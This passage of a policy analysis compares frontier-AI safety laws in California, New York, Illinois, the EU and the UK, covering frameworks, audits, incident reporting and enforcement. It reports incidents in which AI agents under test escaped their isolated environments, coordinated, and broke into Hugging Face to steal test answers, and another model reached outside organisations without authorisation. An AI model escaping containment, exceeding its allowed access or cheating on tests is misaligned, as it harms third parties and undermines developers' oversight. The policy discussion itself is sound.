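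By 10 April the company must also publish its report on the model, summarizing its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. In this case, they had no role. Readers might not yet know that the company has weakened a recent promise, because it can wait until 1 May to publish the change. If it uses the whole 30 days, customers could be using the model for three weeks while the old promise remains on the company's website. The company would then be open to the accusation that it was misleading the public about its compliance, although the statute excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

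The company breaks the law if it instead releases the model on 10 April and amends the framework on 12 April, because its promise of an outside test is still in force at the release. It also breaks the law if it misses the 30-day deadline or claims that an outside laboratory approved the safeguards. The framework must still discuss outside assessors, since that is one of the ten compulsory topics, but the company can legally promise almost nothing about them.

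SB 53 works best against a company that breaks a promise through carelessness or hides that it has broken one. A company that plans ahead can legally lower its standards, but it must do so publicly.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stricter than SB 53 when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

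The amendments replaced much of the original RAISE Act with California's wording and removed the duty not to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If Hochul had objected only to vagueness, legislators could have defined unreasonable risk more precisely.

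New York kept a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents, 72 hours. It also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), can make rules. This may prove the most important difference from SB 53, because a regulator can fill in missing detail without another bill. Large developers must also file disclosure statements with the state.

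Illinois restored the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

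Late amendments, described by the local radio station My Rewind 93.5, caused the delay. They clarified who qualifies as an auditor, what an audit covers and how auditors must protect trade secrets, in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and others. They also specified that private citizens cannot sue under the act. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation.

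Illinois's auditors compare a developer's conduct with its own framework. Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. In the example above, an auditor with access to internal records could discover that the company released the model two days before amending its framework. But if the company had amended the framework first, the auditor would have no grounds to fault it for replacing the outside test with a staff review. The scheme also depends on there being enough competent auditors by 2028.

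*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's bill lost a similar audit requirement during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. The table shows what happened to the main duties in each state.

| Duty | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (amended 2026) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
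| Publish and follow a safety plan | Proposed | Kept | Kept | Kept, from 2028 |
| Report serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | Kept |
| Hold back a model that poses unreasonable risk | Proposed | Not included | Dropped | Not included |
| Be able to shut a model down | Proposed | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Planned from 2030, then dropped | Dropped | Every year from 2028 |
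| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million | Cut to $1 million, $3 million for repeats | $3 million |

### Alleged violations and enforcement in 2026

Of the three laws, only California's was in force during 2026. The first prominent allegation under it came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework prescribed extra safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before the release (Fortune, 2026).

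OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods, which OpenAI did not think this model had. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model.

OpenAI broke its framework if the Midas Project's reading was the only reasonable one, and a clarification at release could not change that. If the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI could choose the reading that suited it.

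In a much more serious event in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Mission Local, they were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents coordinated on a message board they had found, and 700 joined the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

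At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Two of the four kinds of reportable incident require someone to be hurt, and a third, catastrophic harm, requires mass casualties or damage above $1 billion. The provision on deception is harder to rule out. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and they did so in a cybersecurity test, not one designed to provoke deception. But it is debatable whether they deceived the developer or revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI, which examined the reporting duties in all three state laws, considers the answer "far from clear".

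The public learned of the attack because OpenAI and outside investigators chose to disclose it. In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law. In September, Wiener and Alex Bores, the sponsors of the California and New York acts, joined the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech in calling for a voluntary industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. The legislators had spent the previous two years turning companies' voluntary commitments into law.

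Bonta relied on older law when he sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports the complaint's allegation that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

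The state is seeking damages and a court order to stop the risky activities. Both would go further than SB 53, which does not provide for injunctions against unsafe testing and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A nuisance claim also lets a court consider whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable, a judgment SB 53 leaves to the company. The court will have to decide whether nuisance law applies to an AI laboratory's internal tests.

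### Disclosure without a standard of safety

Critics say these laws require developers to describe their safety measures but don't require the measures to be adequate. On the text alone, they are right, and the California legislature effectively agreed. Its findings in SB 53 acknowledge that the act creates transparency, but that collective safety will also depend partly on developers taking due care. SB 1047 would have made due care a legal duty.

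Supporters reply that nobody yet knows enough to define adequate safety in a statute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Legislating too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence for better rules later. The group has ties to both sides of the law it assesses, as Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report, has since joined Anthropic, and another member now works for the state's emergency office.

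The argument is persuasive about detailed technical rules, because a test written into law in 2024 would probably be useless by now. It is less persuasive about a general duty of care, which requires whatever precautions are reasonable at the time and needs no test in the statute. Opponents can fairly object that developers would not know in advance which precautions a court would accept.

Supporters can also point to effects that do not depend on penalties. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with a text the company had a legal duty to follow. Frameworks also sometimes restrain the companies that write them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August after finding that the model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. SB 53 makes it riskier to ignore such a threshold, but the law may have had little to do with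 the decision, because the Hugging Face attack a month earlier had given OpenAI strong reasons for caution.

The July attack is the strongest evidence against the laws as they stand. Supporters wanted the laws to give states early evidence of danger, but one law, as the state read it, did not require a report when agents escaped a laboratory and attacked another company. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must get enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the outside evaluation of models. Legislators could fix the reporting gap by requiring reports of escapes that hurt nobody, much as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. Requiring frameworks to be good enough would be harder, because the state would have to set the standard or appoint someone who can.

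California's legislators returned to both problems on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to place independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, which he thinks would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. He also endorses Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, a far more aggressive bill that would limit how much computing power developers devote to AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. He admits that a year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill because he feared the state would implement it badly. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns that some of the proposals could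 conflict with a draft bill in Congress that would displace state laws on model development for three years.

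## The European Union's code of practice under the AI Act

California took documents that companies already published and made them compulsory. The European Union started with the law. Its AI Act of 2024 imposed broad duties on the developers of the most capable models, and a year later a voluntary code of practice set out what those duties meant in practice.

### Four duties in the statute

The duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the Act's equivalent of frontier models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. A systemic risk is one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike the US laws on catastrophic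 risk, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of these models to:

- evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from their development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models;
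- give the model and the hardware it runs on an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The article does not define adequate security or set a limit on acceptable risk. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, a developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice. Following the standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, but following a code does not. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that uses neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means" of complying, which the Commission assesses.

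Article 56 of the EU AI Act required the AI Office to have a code ready by 2 May 2025. Developers could help draft it, with support from academics and civil society. If no adequate code existed by 2 August, when developers' duties began to apply, the Commission could write common rules itself, so developers who disliked the drafts could not count on delay to avoid detailed requirements.

### The drafting

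The Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the work. They took nine months and published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties took effect. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, covers only those with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the third chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

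Article 56 had suggested that codes include key performance indicators "as appropriate". The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, contained none, and its drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version. They strengthened the reporting commitments instead. They also cut the commitments for systemic-risk models from 16 in that draft to ten in the final text.

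In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties. This assumption helps explain why the chapter's requirements are so demanding.

### From the framework to the decision to release

A company that signs the chapter starts by writing a safety framework, as large developers must in California. The framework describes tiers of risk and the safeguards the company would need at each. It also estimates when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company must explain whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and of every update within five business days of approving them, and each update includes a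 record of what changed and why. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable.

The framework must also be "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice (the methods that developers already accept as the best available). The company in the California example weakened its framework because its competitors ran no outside tests, which would be a weak justification in Europe.

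The next step is to identify risks. Every signatory must consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model is used to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must then look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that ranges from major accidents to concentration of power. Its tests must include open-ended exploration to find unexpected behaviour. Judging by the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated, this would be new work for most developers.

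For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. However, the final estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must explain why a model that meets its criteria is safe enough, and leave a safety margin in case tests miss something or safeguards fail. The company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the model's risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model,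 add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

This provision is close to the promise companies made in Seoul, and it has no exception for what competitors do. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, but it remains on the Commission's list of signatories. The code therefore still requires it to stop if it finds a risk unacceptable under criteria it writes itself.

Signatories must also protect their models against theft. At a minimum, they must plan for insiders and for a criminal group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The code counts AI models as possible insiders and lists isolated test environments as a way to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. Companies need to plan for state-backed thieves only if they expect them. Requiring more would have raised the problem that Karnofsky described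 at Anthropic, which had no plausible way to provide such protection in time.

### The model report and outside evaluators

By the time a company releases a model, it must give the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation so that officials can judge the tests themselves. It also outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. The company may leave out only what national security law requires it to omit. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

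A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent the AI Office an interim version with the reasons for release and the office thinks the company is acting in good faith. So a model could be on sale for three weeks before officials see the complete test results.

The regulator receives far more information than California's officials do, but the public may learn less than it does in California, because a signatory publishes a summary of its report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

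With two exceptions, qualified outside evaluators who are financially and managerially independent of the company must test the model, in addition to the company's own tests.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have been through the full assessment or have been on the market when the code appeared, provided there is no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially add to the risk, and must not create materially different dangers. The exception mostly helps developers of smaller or weaker models, because a company releasing the most capable model yet would be unlikely to qualify.

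The other exception applies when a company searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company may then rely on its own tests, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues don't specify how large that allowance should be. They also suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a search followed by a test could take eight weeks. A company under pressure to release therefore has some reason to want the search to fail, although it would have to justify the failure in its report.

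### Incident deadlines

The code sets four deadlines for meeting the duty to report serious incidents. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
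| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The code's five-day reporting deadline applies even if no one is hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face appears to be a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, although California officials concluded that it fell below their own reporting threshold. OpenAI could still argue that the Act does not cover a model being tested internally.

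### Who signed, and what a refusal costs

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on checking whether companies that sign the code follow it. The Commission also promised to treat signatories that could not implement everything at once as acting in good faith. Signatories can withdraw at any time and can decline to sign an updated version.

A company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties as one that signs. It must report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code and accounting for the gaps. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about how the company works.

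The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Few of them develop models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. Mistral had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, but by signing the code it committed to writing one for any model with systemic risk.

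xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The company explained at the time that it supported AI safety, but thought other parts of the Act and the code harmed innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Meta refused altogether. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

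### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year they applied. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A 3 percent fine would be €300 million for a company with €10 billion in annual sales, whereas California can impose at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

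The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

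The subject was urgent by then because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents about these incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Euronews). On 9 October the European Commission also convened its scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act, for a meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

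The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission wants to know more about the breaches, including whether they affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed on the record only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

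### Whether the Act covers internal testing

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A second provision excludes the same activities from the Act's scope, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission cannot act on incidents during testing. On the wording alone, the argument is strong for any model that its developer had never released or used outside tests.

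The Act's wording also gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. If everything before release were exempt, "development" would cover little more than later work on models already on sale. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

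Internal use is also different from testing. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says a model can count as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This does not apply to models used purely for internal processes, unless they pose systemic risk. Commission guidance, summarised in the Commission's *General FAQ*, extends the duties to internal processes that affect the rights of people in the EU. This may be one reason officials asked whether the attacks reached European organisations. The outcome could depend on details such as whether the companies had already released the models or were using them to run their services.

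Both companies signed the code, which commits them to managing risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But the code is voluntary, and a company can be fined only for breaching the Act. If the research exemption covers these tests, the companies could have broken their commitments under the code without breaking the law.

A win for the companies would leave a large gap, because the summer's attacks happened during internal testing. EU legislators could close the gap by narrowing the exemption, for example by excluding tests that give a powerful model a way to reach outside systems.

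### Too many demands, or too much trust

Meta's complaint that the code exceeds the Act is partly right. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, samples of test results, six-month development plans or a duty to stop. The code's pre-release requirements may also exceed the Act, if the lawyers are right about the research exemption.

Article 56 asked for a code that set out measures and procedures for managing systemic risk, and a text that merely repeated Article 55 would not have helped anyone. Companies are free not to sign the code, as Meta chose to do. The Commission invites companies that don't sign to compare their own measures with it and warns them to expect more questions. The code is therefore likely to influence how officials judge every developer. Even so, Meta can argue that a different method complies with the Act, and the Commission could fine it only by showing that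 it had breached the Act itself.

The opposite complaint, that companies still judge their own risk, is more serious. Each signatory chooses its own tiers, estimates its risks and decides whether they are acceptable, with no common limit. Two companies could get identical test results from equally capable models, make opposite decisions and both comply with the code. Dropping the performance indicators also left outsiders without a shared measure of whether the system is working.

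Unlike California's attorney general, the Commission can challenge the developer's judgement itself. It sees the developer's full reasoning, can test the model, and can conclude that the developer has not done enough to reduce the risk.

To use that power well, the AI Office needs people who can argue with a frontier developer about its own model. The code's chairs and vice-chairs called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit and recommended copying the UK's AISI, which recruits leading researchers with pay that is unusually high for government. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) puts the number working on safety at 40.

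The planned investigations may not test this power, because they concern models that escaped their developers' control. A harder case would be a company that follows every step of the code and submits a careful report, but accepts more risk than the Commission thinks it should.

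## The United Kingdom and China, where the promised law has not come

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the EU code's drafters held up as an example for the AI Office, has no legal power over developers and tests only the models they choose to show it. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to put this arrangement into law, but ministers have still not published a bill. China has also put off a general AI law, although its government already controls which AI services reach the public.

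### From Bletchley to the promised bill

In November 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, governments and leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed that governments would help test new frontier models before and after release. Britain recorded the agreement in a chair's statement, which set no deadline for handing over a model and no penalty for withholding one. China signed the summit's general declaration but did not join the testing agreement.

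The government launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the same summit, and said the institute would not be a regulator or certify models as safe. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have given the institute any form of early access. But by the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

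Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said in February 2024 that a Labour government would turn the agreement into law. Companies would have to tell the government when they planned to build models above a certain capability level, and to share the results of their safety tests. Labour's manifesto for that summer's election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The new government repeated the commitment in July's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for the parliamentary session, but did not list an AI bill among those it would introduce.

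Kyle, by then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that the voluntary agreements were working and that the government would legislate within the following year to make them legally binding. The bill would also take AISI out of his department and make it independent.

Kyle himself showed why independence would matter when, in February 2025, he replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He did not need Parliament's approval because no statute defined the institute's purpose.

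### The missed dates

That same month, the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed publishing the bill from before Christmas to the summer, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year. The original bill was short and would have required companies to hand their models to AISI for testing. Kyle now wanted a wider bill that also dealt with copyright, so a testing requirement for a handful of companies had to wait for a copyright settlement between the whole AI industry and the creative industries.

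Ministers' answers became less specific. In 2025 they usually said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, which does not help with a model still being tested in a laboratory. Replying to a debate on AI safety that December, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told MPs that science, technology and AI would lead the country's prosperity (extracts in Parallel Parliament, 2025). Baroness Lloyd of Effra took a similar line in a Lords debate the following month, opening with the technology's "transformative potential" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

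Rough found that, by October 2026, the UK government had still not introduced legislation on the most powerful models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it the power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used that power.

Pressure grew after July, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting requirements applied to such an incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). According to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026), members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

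On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and to stop developers passing legal liability to the businesses that use their systems. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that a single regulator should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement".

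This would be a very different law from the one Kyle described. Kyle wanted to bind a few frontier developers, whereas the committee was mainly concerned with harms such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and the unfair disciplining of workers. A bill could deal with all of these without giving AISI the right to see an unreleased model.

Narayan, whom Burnham had promoted to attend cabinet, told Parliament on 12 October that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. In his statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he announced stronger cyber defences and a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as still struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

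### The Manchester Compact

Burnham had already chosen an international route. In September he said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a global agreement on AI, and he presented the country as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The presidency runs through 2027, and the G20 includes both the United States and China.

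He gave the plan a name and some content on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents;
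- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget to test frontier models, fund AI-powered cyber defences and protect schools, hospitals and councils.

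He did not announce an AI bill. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that he wanted international principles to come first. An agreement that included the United States and China could cover laboratories that British law cannot. But G20 leaders work by consensus and their declarations are not binding, so even a successful agreement would need national laws to enforce it. Britain could enact the second and third guardrails now by requiring companies that sell models in the country to report incidents and undergo independent checks. If it waits for an international agreement, it may get only more promises like those made at Bletchley and Seoul.

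A second parliamentary committee had recommended acting both domestically and internationally. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), published twelve days before Burnham spoke, set out domestic measures for the short and medium term and asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety.

### What AISI can do, and what it cannot compel

AISI tests models before and after release and tells developers what it finds so that they can fix problems. Its success depends on cooperation and on its ability to recruit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considers both worth protecting, but says that cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public and company assessments of a model differ.

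Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 30 June and offers it to AISI on 16 June. The institute would like four weeks, which is about the minimum that the EU's code suggests for most evaluations. It can run a shorter test or finish after the launch. If its staff discover on 28 June that a user can easily get round the safeguards against weapons advice, they can warn the developer, who may well delay the release, but they cannot order a delay. The developer could also have waited until after the release to share the model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

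AISI is free to write about its work, but it depends on the companies it reports on for access to their next models, and they could refuse that access after a damaging report. When AISI published its first test results, in May 2024, it did not name the five models it had tested.

A statute could change each part of this arrangement, though only if its drafters dealt with each one separately:

| Matter | Under the voluntary agreements | What a statute could add |
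|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer decides whether to share a model, and which version | A duty to supply every model above a threshold, including those used only in-house |
| Timing | The developer decides | A minimum testing period before release |
| Incidents | The developer chooses whether to tell AISI | A reporting deadline that also covers escapes in which nobody is hurt |
| Publication | AISI depends on the developer's goodwill | A right to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets |
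| Release | AISI can only advise | A power to delay or restrict a release, with a right of appeal |
| Independence | Ministers can change AISI's purpose | A purpose set by Parliament |

The bill Kyle described would have covered access and independence. He did not promise a power to delay a release, so a company could have handed over its model, been told it was dangerous and released it anyway. Merely making the Bletchley agreement binding would have achieved even less, because it set no deadlines.

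The committee's list of ten gaps goes well beyond testing and includes the lack of any definition of acceptable risk, weak controls on training and internal use, the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment, and poor protection for whistleblowers. The committee argues that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with a government that answers to Parliament. A power to halt a model depends on such a decision, because a court reviewing a halt order would want to know what standard the model had failed.

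The government may be seeking some of these powers already. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that ministers had added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that reading is correct, ministers could gain a right of access without a separate AI bill. When Burnham described the cyber bill on 30 November, he said it would set tougher rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, which would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. He did not mention a power to inspect AI companies or test their systems. Parliament has not yet passed the bill.

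### The reasons for waiting

On BBC One on 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for mandatory independent testing and warned that a British law could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away. The interview came after a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

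Reynolds's worry about access has some basis. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about the EU's rules, and Britain is a smaller market that companies could more easily leave. Most leading models also come from firms in the United States and China, as *Guardrails for growth* acknowledges, so a British law could do little about agents escaping from a laboratory in California.

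Britain could still set conditions for selling a model in its market, as the EU does. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the EU's code, which commits them to providing more than AISI has ever received. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London. Avoiding regulation does not guarantee access to models either. Britain had no AI law in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models.

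In 2025 ministers put off the promised law mainly because they wanted good relations with a US administration that was attacking European regulation of American technology companies. That reason has weakened, since three US states now have laws on frontier models and the federal government wants to test models before release. But federal testing is still voluntary, so a British duty to submit models for testing would go further than US federal policy.

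Ministers also hope that AI will bring growth. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output a year. The committee thinks that Britain will see these gains only if people trust the technology, and that escapes from test environments have damaged that trust. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says that regulation need not hold back growth. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan agreed that Britain would capture the opportunity only if people adopted AI with trust.

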